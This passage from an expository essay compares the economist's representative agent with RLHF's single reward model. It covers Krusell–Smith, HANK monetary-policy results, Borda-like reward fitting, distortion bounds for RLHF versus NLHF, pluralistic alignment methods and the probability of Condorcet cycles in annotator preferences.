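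Kirman concludes that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial". That conclusion is too strong if a population can nearly meet Gorman's condition, and six years later two economists found a model economy that nearly meets it.

### When average wealth is nearly enough

Krusell and Smith (1998), in *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*, modelled households that save because they sometimes lose their jobs and cannot insure against this. The households need to predict future wages and interest rates, which depend on how much everyone saves. In principle, they would have to know how much wealth every other household has. Krusell and Smith let them use only average wealth, with one simple forecasting rule for good times and another for bad times. In simulations of the economy, these rules accounted for all but about two millionths of the variation in the next period's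 (log) average wealth (R² = 0.999998).

Preston and Roca (2006) trace this success to the households' saving, which is almost linear in their own wealth. This is close to Gorman's condition, with saving in place of spending on a good and wealth in place of income. If two households save nearly the same fraction of an extra dollar, moving a dollar from one to the other hardly changes total saving. The poorest households behave differently, but they own so little that they barely affect the total.

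The first version of the model had far too little inequality. The richest 1% of households owned 3% of all wealth, compared with about 30% in the United States. So Krusell and Smith let households differ slightly in patience. Each household valued the next quarter at about 0.986 to 0.993 times the current one, and its patience typically changed about once in a generation. These small differences compounded over decades and raised the share of the richest 1% to 24%.

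When households differed in patience, average wealth remained an excellent predictor, but the economy no longer behaved like one with a single standard household. The correlation between total consumption and output rose from about 0.70 to about 0.83, compared with 0.69 in a model with one representative household. It rose because more households had little saved, and their spending followed their income. Krusell and Smith's result therefore suggests that an economist may need only average wealth to forecast an economy, but the forecast may still be wrong if the economist assumes that the average household behaves like the standard textbook one.

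### The same total by a different route

Later models include more detail about households with few savings they can easily spend. When a central bank cuts interest rates, saving becomes less rewarding, so some households spend more, which is the direct effect. Their spending raises other people's earnings, and those people then spend more, which is the indirect effect.

Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018), in *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, compared the two effects. (HANK stands for "heterogeneous agent New Keynesian", a type of model with varied households and with prices or wages that adjust slowly.) In the simplest version with a representative household, the direct effect's share of the total is

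η/(ρ + η),

where η is how fast the interest rate returns to normal and ρ is the rate at which the household discounts the future. The household also spends only a fraction ρ of any extra income each quarter. With realistic values of 0.5 for η and 0.005 for ρ, the direct effect makes up 99% of the total.

Now suppose 30% of households live hand to mouth, spending all their income as it arrives. If the rate cut would have raised spending by 100 in a population of savers, it now directly raises it by only 70. That 70 becomes income, and the hand-to-mouth households receive 30% of it and spend it, adding 21. That 21 becomes income too, which adds another 6.3, and so on. All the rounds add up to 100, the same total as before, but 30 of it now comes through people's incomes.

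In their full model, Kaplan and colleagues gave households both money they could spend at once and assets that were costly to sell, such as a home. Even some fairly wealthy households could then live hand to mouth, as surveys show some do. The direct effect fell to about 20% of the total response. The total was almost 50% larger than with a representative household, but its size depended heavily on other assumptions. When all company profits went into the assets that were costly to sell, the total was almost the same as with a representative household, and the direct effect was still only 22% of it.

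If people respond directly to interest rates, a central bank only needs to change the rates. If most of a rate change's effect comes through wages and taxes, the bank also depends on how employers and the government react, which it doesn't control.

### Which results depend on the differences

Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2025), in *Fiscal and Monetary Policy with Heterogeneous Agents*, reviewed what a decade of such models had found. In a follow-up article, Auclert, Rognlie and Straub (2026), in *Understanding the Macroeconomic Implications of Heterogeneity*, compared them with the spending of Norwegian lottery winners, who spent about half of their winnings in the first year. The representative household does well on some questions and badly on others:

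| Question | Representative household | Varied households |
|---|---|---|
| How much does output rise if the government spends 1 more and raises taxes by 1? | 1 | 1 |
| How much does an interest rate cut raise output, if the government has no debt? | Same | Same |
| What does a tax cut paid for by borrowing do to output? | Nothing | Raises it for a long time |
| How much of a windfall do people spend in the first year? | About 5% | About 50% |

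The first two results hold exactly in Auclert and colleagues' model, and the first holds for any mix of households. For interest rates, households that spend more of any extra income respond less to the rate itself, and the two differences cancel out. This cancellation requires some special assumptions, including that everyone's earnings rise in proportion when output rises. When the government has some debt, the totals are still close.

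The two kinds of model predict different responses to a tax cut. A representative household knows it will have to repay the government's borrowing through higher taxes later, so it saves the whole tax cut. In a model with varied households, they spend part of it at once. Their spending becomes income for other people, who spend part of it too. Poorer households run down their extra savings fastest, so the wealth gradually moves to richer households that spend little of it. Output stays higher even after the government begins to raise taxes again.

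Economists still disagree about how much differences between households matter for the effects of interest rates. *When Does Household Heterogeneity Matter for Aggregate Fluctuations?* (Gong, 2025) attributes 62% of the consumption response in one model with varied households to effects that a representative household would also show, and the rest to redistribution. In *HANK and the Transmission of Shocks to Demand and Supply* (2025), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, the initial rise in consumption is about two-thirds as large with varied households as with a representative one, whereas most earlier studies found that differences between households make the response larger. So whether the totals are nearly equal depends on details such as who owns companies and whose wages rise first, and an economist would have to measure these before assuming that the totals match in a particular country.

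Adding varied households to a model doesn't fix every fault either. Both kinds of simple model predict that consumption will respond to interest rates at once, but most evidence shows a delay. Auclert and colleagues reproduce the delay by changing a different assumption, so that people's expectations adjust slowly.

A model with a representative household can thus predict well enough how much an interest rate cut raises output, yet be wrong about how the cut works and badly wrong about a tax rebate. Modellers have to test the simplification separately for each result they want to use. Matching the population's choices is not enough to show that a model can judge which policy is better for people, because Jerison's representative matches every choice and still prefers what both people it represents oppose.

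## What happens when AI is trained on many people's judgments as if they came from one?

Developers of language models create a version of the representative agent when they fit one reward model to many people's choices, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical user". How well this user represents the real users depends on how much the real users disagree and whether their choices reveal how strongly they feel.

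### From comparisons to a single score

RLHF starts with a language model that can already answer prompts. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each response y a score r(y). They usually assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that someone prefers y to y′ is

P(y over y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

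On this curve, a response that scores 1 point higher than another is chosen 73% of the time. The error-prone human in the off-switch game followed the same curve. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

The formula has no term for who is choosing, so it treats annotators as interchangeable. Suppose 70% of annotators always prefer response A to response B, and the other 30% always prefer B. The best fit puts A about 0.85 points above B. The gap would be the same if every annotator slightly preferred A and picked it 70% of the time. Always answering with A would suit everyone in that second case, but in the first it would give 30% of people the response they like less.

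In the last step, developers train the language model to maximize the average score of its responses minus a penalty for drifting from the original model. The penalty is λ times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new response probabilities have moved from the original ones. The optimal model multiplies the original probability of each response y by e^(r(y)/λ), where r(y) is the response's score, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

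If the original model gives A and B equally often and λ is 1, the trained model gives A 70% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If λ is 0.1, it gives A 99.98% of the time. A weak penalty can make the model give the majority's answer almost every time, even when many annotators prefer the other one.

### Training as a Borda count

When annotators disagree, fitting one score to their judgments amounts to holding a vote under a rule close to one that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century. A response's Borda score is the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

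The exact result applies to one prompt, with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can give every response any score. At the best fit, a small change to r(y) cannot make the recorded choices any more likely. Setting the corresponding derivative to zero gives

average of P(y over z) = average of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where both averages run over randomly drawn alternatives z. The left side is y's Borda score. The right side rises with r(y), and it is the same function of r(y) for every response. So one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

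Halpern's survey traces the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work and credits Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell with restating the result for RLHF. The result holds even if no single set of scores could reproduce everyone's choices.

Suppose a user asks whether their business plan is any good, and the model can give a blunt, a balanced or an evasive answer. Sixty-five percent of annotators rank the answers blunt, balanced, evasive, from best to worst, and the other 35% rank them balanced, evasive, blunt. The blunt answer wins 65% of its comparisons against each of the others. The balanced answer wins only 35% against the blunt one but 100% against the evasive one, for an average of 67.5%. RLHF therefore gives the balanced answer the highest reward, although most annotators prefer the blunt one.

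Borda scores reward broad acceptability in this way. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests this may be one reason trained models can feel like "the safe average", even without explicit safety training. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, call the single reward model a "majoritarian compromise". That description fits a choice between two responses, but with three or more, a compromise response can score higher than the majority's favourite, as it does here.

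The winner can also depend on how many versions of an answer are in the comparisons. Suppose the model also produces a paraphrase of the balanced answer, and annotators are evenly split between the two versions. Each version now has an average win rate of (35 + 100 + 50)/3 = 61.7%, while the blunt answer still averages 65% and so takes first place, although nobody has changed their mind. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this could easily happen by accident.

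Halpern describes a fix by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours. Someone must still decide which responses count as close. Many developers replace annotators' individual labels with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model. This changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which counts how many head-to-head majority votes each response wins. The blunt answer would then come first whether or not the paraphrase is included.

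A real reward model uses the same parameters to score every response, so its scores can't be set independently. Sharing parameters lets the model score responses that no annotator has seen, but it can also cause a worse failure than an unwelcome compromise. Ge and colleagues, whose work Halpern also reviews, proved that a fitted linear reward model can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second. This happens because fitting the many other comparisons well shifts the parameters enough to reverse the unanimous preference.

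### A weak majority against a strong minority

Borda scores count how often a response is preferred, not by how much, so they can miss strong preferences, as the majority vote on the restaurant missed Ana's. Suppose 60% of users value response A at 0.1 and response B at 0, while 40% value A at 0 and B at 0.9. A gets the higher Borda score because more users prefer it, but its average utility is only 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, compared with 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for B.

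Average utility is a common target in this research. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) defends it with a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. The theorem assumes that each person's preferences and society's satisfy the standard axioms for choice under risk, that society treats everyone alike, and that society is indifferent whenever everyone is. Under these assumptions, society must rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities. The sum still requires a common scale for different people's utilities.

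Now let each user choose according to their own Bradley–Terry model, picking A over B with probability σ(β(u(A) − u(B))), where u is that user's utility and a larger β means less choice noise. The result depends on β:

| | β = 5 | β = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| How often the 60% group picks A | 62% | 88% |
| How often the 40% group picks A | 1% | almost never |
| How often A wins overall | 38% | 53% |
| Response with the higher reward | B | A |

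RLHF ranks the better response first when people choose more noisily, meaning when β is lower. With β = 5, the 60% group's preference is so weak that its choices are not far from coin flips, so the 40% group's strong preference decides the result. With β = 20, people usually choose the response they prefer even when the preference is slight, so the majority outvotes the minority despite caring less. RLHF ranks A first once β exceeds about 16.

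Gölz and colleagues suggest that β would be about 4.6 if a user picked the worst response over the best one 1% of the time. If β were 16, this would happen about once in ten million choices. People are rarely that consistent. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* analyses a set of choices about which patient should receive a kidney, in which respondents answered 6.9% of repeated questions inconsistently. But those inconsistencies could all be on close calls, so they don't show how often people would choose the worst option over the best.

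### How much average utility can training lose?

Gölz and colleagues measure the loss by dividing the highest average utility any model could achieve by the average utility the trained model achieves. They call this ratio, for the population where it is largest, distortion. Each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1. In the example with β = 20, always answering with A gives an average utility of 0.06 when 0.36 was possible, so the ratio for that population is 6.

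Some distortion is unavoidable. If each user makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)),

which is close to β/2 when β is large. This holds even with unlimited users.

The proof uses a population whose choices don't reveal which response is best. Suppose β = 4.6 and about 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and all others at 0, while everyone else values the special response at 0 and all others at 0.01. When the special response is compared with another, the small group almost always picks it, and the large group picks the other slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every comparison between two responses splits 50–50. But the special response has an average utility of 0.023, and the others have just under 0.01. A training method can't identify the special response from these comparisons, so if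 there are many responses, it will almost always choose a different one and achieve less than half of the possible average utility.

Two comparisons from the same person could help, because a user who strongly prefers the special response would choose it both times. The lower bound still applies to RLHF in that case, but it might not apply to some other methods. Halpern reports that, under some conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to determine how common each type of preference is. How long people take to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

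Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the best possible guarantee. Developers estimate how often people would prefer one response to another, rather than fitting a reward model, and train two language models against each other to produce the response people prefer. They train towards an equilibrium, where no other allowed model would win more than half of its comparisons with the trained one. In the business-plan example, without a drift penalty, NLHF would always give the blunt answer, because most people prefer it to each of the others. If majority preferences form a cycle, so that no response beats all the others, the trained model chooses among several responses at random.

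The guarantee has a short proof. For utilities between 0 and 1, the probability that a user picks x over y is at most

1/2 + β(u(x)/4 − ℓ·u(y)), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

Let x come from the NLHF model and y from the best allowed model. At equilibrium, the NLHF model wins at least half of these comparisons on average, so a quarter of its average utility must be at least ℓ times that of the best model. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the lower bound. When β is about 4.6, this bound is 2.34, so NLHF achieves at least 43% of the best allowed model's average utility. The guarantee holds for any set of preferences, any original model and any limit on drift.

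The known guarantees for RLHF are weaker than those for NLHF. Without a limit on drift, RLHF's distortion is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of the NLHF figure. That square is about 5.5 when β is 4.6. With a limit on drift, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

In an example of the exponential case with β = 10, one user in 5,000 values response b at 1 and everything else at 0. The rest value response c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Almost everyone prefers c, so a and b both lose nearly all their comparisons with it, but b loses slightly fewer because the few users who value it almost always choose it over c. If c appears in the data 100,000 times as often as a or b, the comparisons with c outweigh the direct ones between a and b, and b gets a higher reward than a.

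This would do no harm if the model could answer with c. But suppose the original model almost never gives c, and the drift limit allows training to shift probability only between a and b. RLHF then moves almost all of it to b, which has an average utility of 0.0002, about 500 times less than the roughly 0.1 that a would have given. Gölz and colleagues also prove that the loss can be unlimited when developers compare pairs of correlated responses rather than independently drawn ones.

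The example depends on a very large mismatch between the responses people compared and those the original model gives. Developers often collect comparisons of the model's own responses, which would reduce the mismatch. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF's distortion can be when there is no mismatch. They are more concerned about public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models. Chatbot Arena fits the same Bradley–Terry model to these comparisons and deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

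NLHF has a better guarantee, but it doesn't do better in every case. With only two responses, the two methods pick the same winner. In the example with 60% and 40% groups and β = 20, A wins 53% of comparisons, so NLHF without a limit on drift also always answers with A. NLHF has also been harder to train. According to Cai and colleagues, one line of research guarantees only that the average of all the versions produced during training approaches the equilibrium, while another extends this guarantee to the final version, the one developers would want to release.

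### Giving different people different answers

Results can be good on average but poor for some groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the NLHF guarantee to many groups of users at once. Its method gives different users different mixes of responses, based on the information available about them. If the groups don't overlap, developers can run NLHF on each one separately. But a user may belong to several groups, such as people over 60, parents and coffee experts, and K overlapping groups can produce up to 2^K combinations, most of them with little data.

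Brodkey and colleagues train one system that keeps a separate mix for each group and combines the mixes for all of a user's groups. With enough comparisons, every group gets the same guarantee that NLHF gives the whole population, measured against the best single mix for that group. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response, and the drift limit allows the system to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1 (no loss). If group membership is unrelated to what people want, the worst case does not improve.

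Other researchers have proposed changing the goal or using several reward models. MaxMin-RLHF, by Chakraborty and colleagues, learns a reward model for each cluster of annotators and maximizes the lowest reward among the clusters. Personalization estimates a separate reward function for each user. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models so that, for any two responses, the share of models that score the first higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. A system could then pick one of these reward models at random for each request.

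Applied to the true utilities in the earlier example, these ideas give very different results:

| What the system does | Utility for the 60% group | Utility for the 40% group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Always gives B | 0 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| Gives A 60% of the time, matching the split | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Gives A 90% of the time, maximizing the lower utility | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
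| Gives each group its favourite | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.42 |

Maximizing the lower utility makes the groups equal, but their average utility is a quarter of what B would give. The 60% group can never get more than 0.1, so the system gives up much of the other group's utility to bring the 60% group close to that limit. Matching the split between annotators preserves their disagreement but ignores how strongly they feel, as RLHF does when choices are nearly noise-free.

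Personalization does best in this example because each person can have a different answer. It can't settle who gets a kidney, because that one decision affects several people. Most users also provide too little feedback to train a separate model for each of them, so personalization methods have to assume that people's preferences share some simple structure. Halpern and colleagues warn that personalization can create echo chambers. They also doubt fixed groups, since people with the same recorded traits can still disagree sharply.

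### How much do real people lose?

RLHF's defenders can point out that it has worked well in practice, and Halpern accepts that it has succeeded on tasks where evaluators largely agree. If everyone shares the same utilities and the Bradley–Terry model is right, one reward model recovers those utilities, and the problems with strong minorities disappear. A single score is much easier to defend for whether code runs than for how to discuss abortion.

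Worst-case results also don't show how large the losses usually are. Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on the ratings that 3,369 people gave to four coffees. They treated the ratings as utilities and used them to simulate one comparison per person. With β = 4, the group that did worst under their method had an average distortion of 1.09, compared with a theoretical upper limit of about 2.07. With noise-free choices, where the theory guarantees no limit, the figure was 1.08.

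One mix of coffees for everyone served some groups less well. With noise-free choices, the distortion for the worst-off group was 1.28 under NLHF, compared with 1.12 under an untrained system that picked coffees at random. NLHF raised the average for the whole population but lowered it for several groups. Brodkey and colleagues chose the groups by judgment, partly to include some with unusual preferences, so these figures don't describe a typical group. They did not test an RLHF reward model.

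*Algorithmic Impact* comes closer to measuring the loss from pooling real annotators' judgments. It fits a utility function to each person's choices in four datasets, then calculates how much total utility a system would lose if it answered each question as a randomly chosen person would. Utility here means the gain over picking one of a question's two options at random.

| Choices about | Utility lost |
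|---|---|
| Which patient should receive a kidney | 15.7% |
| Which language-model response is better (2,387 annotators) | 26.0% |
| Which organization should receive donated food | 31.0% |
| Whom a vehicle should spare in an unavoidable accident | 41.8% |

Pooled RLHF behaves like this system if annotators' choices are noise-free, each annotator has the same weight on every question, and the questions in training match those in use. The losses are limited, and they are smaller where majorities are clearer. In theory, a system that copies random people can lose almost everything when a few people care intensely about something that most others mildly oppose, but this pattern did not generally arise in the four datasets.

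Part of the loss comes from randomizing rather than from ignoring strong feelings. Suppose 80 people prefer one answer, 20 prefer the other, and all feel equally strongly. Always giving the majority's answer produces a net gain of 80 − 20 = 60. Copying a random person gives the majority's answer 80% of the time, for a net gain of 0.8 × 60 − 0.2 × 60 = 36, which is a loss of 40%. A developer who used a weak drift penalty would avoid most of this loss, because the model would nearly always give the majority's answer. The figures in the table are therefore not direct estimates of the loss from a deployed chatbot.

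Some annotators were worse off than if the system had chosen at random. This happened under both RLHF and the system that maximized total utility, so a better average would not have protected them. *Algorithmic Impact* shows that developers can set a minimum for each person's utility, although this lowers the average.

Two other studies compare one reward model with several. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), pooling all users' data into one reward model produced lower social welfare than fitting separate models to two, three or five groups of users with similar preferences. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026), a preliminary study, reward models fitted to groups of workers predicted those groups' choices more accurately than a shared model did. Such accuracy can improve a lot on questions that hardly matter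 to anyone.

The critics of RLHF also simplify preferences. Gölz and colleagues assume that every user follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same β. They could therefore mistake a 50–50 choice for near-indifference when the user cares a great deal but wasn't paying attention. *Algorithmic Impact* fits a Bradley–Terry model to each person separately, but it has the same problem because it treats people who choose more consistently as caring more. Its assumption that utility is a weighted sum of features seems to matter less. When the analysis added squared terms and treated the new utilities as the true ones, a system built on the simpler utilities lost 0.9% to 4.0% of total utility.

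Gölz and colleagues also analyse one prompt at a time. A real reward model learns from millions of comparisons across different prompts. This may help it when there is little data on one prompt, but may also cause failures such as reversing a preference that everyone shares.

One advantage of ignoring strength of feeling is that people gain nothing by exaggerating it. If a system added up users' reported utilities, the 60% group in the earlier example could claim to value A at 1 and win. *Algorithmic Impact* proves that pooled RLHF gives annotators no reason to misreport in the noise-free case, if their utilities are weighted sums of features and the training questions match those in use. A method that gives extra weight to minorities with strong feelings needs some way to check that those feelings are as strong as reported.

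To measure the loss from a single reward model directly, researchers would need to know how much each annotator values each response, from a source other than the comparisons used in training. The coffee study had this information in its ratings but didn't train a reward model. *Algorithmic Impact* used real comparisons of language-model responses, but it inferred the annotators' utilities from those same comparisons.

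## How often do group preferences run in circles?

A reward model gives each response a number, so it always puts responses in order. A group's preferences may have no such order. Suppose three people rank answers A, B and C:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | A | B | C |
| Second person | B | C | A |
| Third person | C | A | B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This is called a majority cycle, or a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Each person's preferences are consistent, but whichever answer the group picks, a majority prefers a different one.

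For decades, theorists estimating how often such cycles happen mostly used a preference distribution that is easy to calculate with.

### When every ranking is equally likely

Impartial culture is the assumption that each voter independently picks a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. There are six ways to rank three options, so three voters can have 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle requires either the three rankings in the table, one per voter, or their three reversals. There are six ways to assign each set to the voters, so 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%, are cyclic.

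With more voters, the probability rises to a limit of about 8.8%. If the three pairwise votes were independent coin flips, they would form a cycle in 2 cases out of 8, or 25%. But anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and this consistency makes cycles rarer. In a large electorate, the margins by which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A follow bell curves with a correlation of −1/3 between each pair, which gives a cycle probability of

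1/4 − (3/2π) × arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

Adding options has a much larger effect. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a majority vote. If there are no ties and no Condorcet winner, there must be a cycle. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) reports that a Condorcet winner exists at least 63% of the time with seven options under impartial culture. With three voters, the probability is about 2.78/√n when the number of options n is large, which is roughly a quarter with 100 options and 3% with 10,000. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* (Sauermann, 2022) extended this result to any odd number of voters.

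### Small departures from randomness

Real voters don't pick their rankings at random. Suppose each voter holds one shared ranking, A then B then C, with probability q, and otherwise picks at random. If two of three voters hold the shared ranking, they form a majority on every question and there is no cycle. If at most one holds it, the chance of a cycle is still 5.6%. The overall probability is therefore

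(1 − q)²(1 + 2q)/18.

When q is 0.5, the chance of a cycle is 2.8%, half the original figure. When q is 0.1, it is 5.4%, so a little agreement barely reduces the chance in a group of three.

In a large group, a q of 0.1 is enough to make cycles very rare. On average, 55% of voters prefer A to B, and the same share prefer B to C and A to C. Any cycle requires chance to reverse at least one of these majorities. With 1,001 voters, that would take a swing of about three standard deviations, so the probability of a cycle is below 0.1%. As the number of voters grows, this probability goes to zero for any q above zero.

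List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, shows that impartial culture is an unstable special case. With three options, if preferences depart from it slightly but systematically, the probability of a cycle approaches either zero or one as the number of voters grows. It approaches one only if the departure follows Condorcet's pattern, for example if a tenth of voters pick at random among the three rankings in the table above and the rest pick at random among all six. Slightly more than half of voters would then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A on average, and a large enough electorate would almost certainly reproduce the cycle. List considers a probability approaching zero more typical, because its conditions are less demanding and because observed cycles are rare.

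Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that impartial culture is the worst case for three options as the number of voters grows without limit. The proof assumes that voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, and that this distribution does not itself contain a majority cycle. Under these conditions, the probability of a cycle never exceeds 8.8%, and it is zero unless all three pairs are exactly tied in the distribution. Tsetlin and colleagues conjecture that impartial culture is also the worst case with more options.

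The result requires both the condition on the number of voters and the condition on the distribution. Suppose 50.2% of a population ranks the options A, B, C, while 24.9% ranks them C, A, B and 24.9% ranks them B, C, A. About three-quarters prefer A to B, and as many prefer B to C, but only 50.2% prefer A to C. In a sample of 1,001 voters, C beats A by chance about 45% of the time, which completes a cycle. In a sample of a million, this almost never happens. So a finite electorate can be far more prone to cycles than impartial culture suggests, even if the population it comes from has no cycle.

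Sauermann considers distributions that may themselves be cyclic. A Condorcet winner is least likely when voters choose only among the n rotations of a single list, as in the table. Three voters facing 100 options then have a Condorcet winner 3% of the time.

### Cycles in real elections

Cycles appear to be rare in elections. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the Prevalence of Condorcet's Paradox*, analysed 253 electoral polls from 59 countries. Their January working paper reported evidence of a cycle in only one poll, and the version published in *Public Choice* later that year found no robust evidence of any. Under impartial culture, about 22 of the 253 would have had cycles even with only three parties in each election. An earlier review of 37 studies, cited by Brandl and colleagues, also concluded that the paradox is probably not widespread.

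This is good evidence that large electorates choosing among a few parties do not behave like voters picking rankings at random. It is weaker evidence about small groups with many options. Brandl and colleagues describe simulations with 15 voters who each prefer options closer to their own position, a common assumption in political science. A Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options but only 59% of the time with 50.

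### When one score can represent a group

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, apply this theory to training on human feedback. By their definition, a reward model captures a group's preferences if it scores one response higher than another whenever a majority prefers the first. They prove that, without ties, such a reward model exists exactly when there is no majority cycle.

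If the majority's preferences form a cycle, no scores can match them. In the table above, A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A, which is impossible. If there are no cycles, the majority's preferences put the responses in order, and any scores that decrease along that order will match them. This argument doesn't depend on how common any ranking is, so the theorem holds for every group, real or invented.

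Even when the theorem guarantees that suitable scores exist, RLHF may not find them. The earlier business-plan example had no cycle, yet RLHF gave the highest reward to a compromise answer instead of the majority's favourite.

If there is a cycle, even the best reward model must make errors. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use a cycle of three responses in which each beats the next two-thirds of the time. The best reward model gives all three the same score, so it predicts an even split where the real split is 67 to 33. They also show that a reward model with more detailed information about responses can run into more of these conflicts, because it has to rank responses that a less detailed model can't tell apart and so scores the same.

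### How often one score fails

Liu and colleagues' second result is about frequency, and it does need a preference distribution. With at least three annotators and n responses, they prove that under impartial culture the probability of at least one cycle is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. To see why it rises so fast, divide the responses into separate groups of three. With three annotators, each group has a 5.6% chance of being cyclic, independently of the others. Among 30 responses there are ten such groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. Among 300 responses it is at least 99.7%.

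Since impartial culture is unrealistic, Liu and colleagues extend the result to the Luce model, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight. An annotator draws a first-place response with probability proportional to its weight, then draws second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1, the first comes top half the time, and the second then beats the third two-thirds of the time. The ranking in order of weight therefore has a probability of 1/3, compared with 1/6 under impartial culture. Cycles still become nearly certain as the number of responses grows, provided all the weights stay between two fixed positive numbers.

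The Luce model rules out cycles in the population that the annotators come from, even though it looks like a large step towards realism. Under the model, a randomly chosen person prefers response y to response y′ with probability λ/(λ + λ′), where λ and λ′ are the two responses' weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of each weight as the reward, so a reward model can represent the population's preferences perfectly. The cycles in the theorem arise because a small sample of annotators differs from that population by chance.

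A cycle among 300 responses may also be harmless. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a majority prefers a fourth to each of them. A system can give that fourth response even though no reward model can capture all the majority preferences.

### Few annotators and many responses

Liu and colleagues fix the number of annotators and let the number of responses grow. Research on elections usually fixes a small number of candidates and lets the number of voters grow. The same distribution can lead to opposite conclusions about how often group preferences run in circles, depending on which number grows.

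Suppose one response has a weight of 100 in the Luce model and a million others each have a weight of 1. A random person prefers the popular response to any particular rival 99% of the time. But with three annotators, each rival has about a 0.03% chance of winning at least two votes, so we can expect around 290 of the million to beat the popular response. With 101 annotators, a rival would need at least 51 votes, and the chance that any of the million gets that many is negligible.

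Liu and colleagues' theorem shows that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows. Dong and colleagues describe it as a result about a growing number of annotators. Adding annotators usually makes cycles less likely, unless the population's preferences are evenly split or themselves cyclic.

Which case is RLHF closer to? Liu and colleagues argue that a language model can produce unlimited responses while the number of annotators is finite, but they acknowledge that annotators usually rank only a few responses. The Community Alignment dataset, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has 3,603 annotators in five countries, and the median annotator completed 26 conversations. So developers may have thousands of annotators but only a handful of judgments about any one prompt. The trained model then chooses among a vast number of possible responses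 for what may be millions of users.

RLHF therefore fits neither limit well. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) examines other differences between elections and RLHF that affect how voting theory applies. The meaning of a cycle depends on whom the reward model is supposed to represent. If it represents three particular annotators, a cycle among them is a real conflict that no scores can settle. If it represents the users, a cycle among three annotators may be sampling error, and collecting more judgments would reveal the majority's order if there is one. Liu and colleagues leave open what happens when the numbers of annotators and responses both grow, which is the case closest to a widely used chatbot.

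### When cycles would help minorities

Liu and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result about Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), the method that trains two models against each other. If there are no ties and no penalty for drifting from the original model, NLHF gives the same response every time if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. Otherwise it mixes at least three responses. In the cycle at the start of this section, it would give each answer a third of the time.

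In the Luce model with bounded weights, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. The decline is roughly proportional to 1/√n with three annotators and n^(−2/3) with five. The probability still goes to zero if some annotators have arbitrary preferences, provided enough of the others follow the Luce model. Liu and colleagues conclude that NLHF is more likely than RLHF to preserve minority preferences.

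Like the impossibility result, this conclusion depends on preference cycles. If preferences about AI responses resemble those in elections, there will usually be a Condorcet winner, and NLHF will protect minorities no better than a majority vote would. A developer who cares about minorities would then need another method.

### Human judgments of AI responses

There seems to be no published estimate of how often majority preferences over AI responses form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of human preferences that fail to form a consistent order. Several studies have measured closely related quantities.

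The nearest human evidence comes from *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021), in which crowd workers compared documents for search queries. After the researchers combined the workers' judgments, 96% of triples were consistent when ties were not allowed, ranging from 91% to 100% across individual queries. But people probably agree more about which document answers a query than about which chatbot response they like best.

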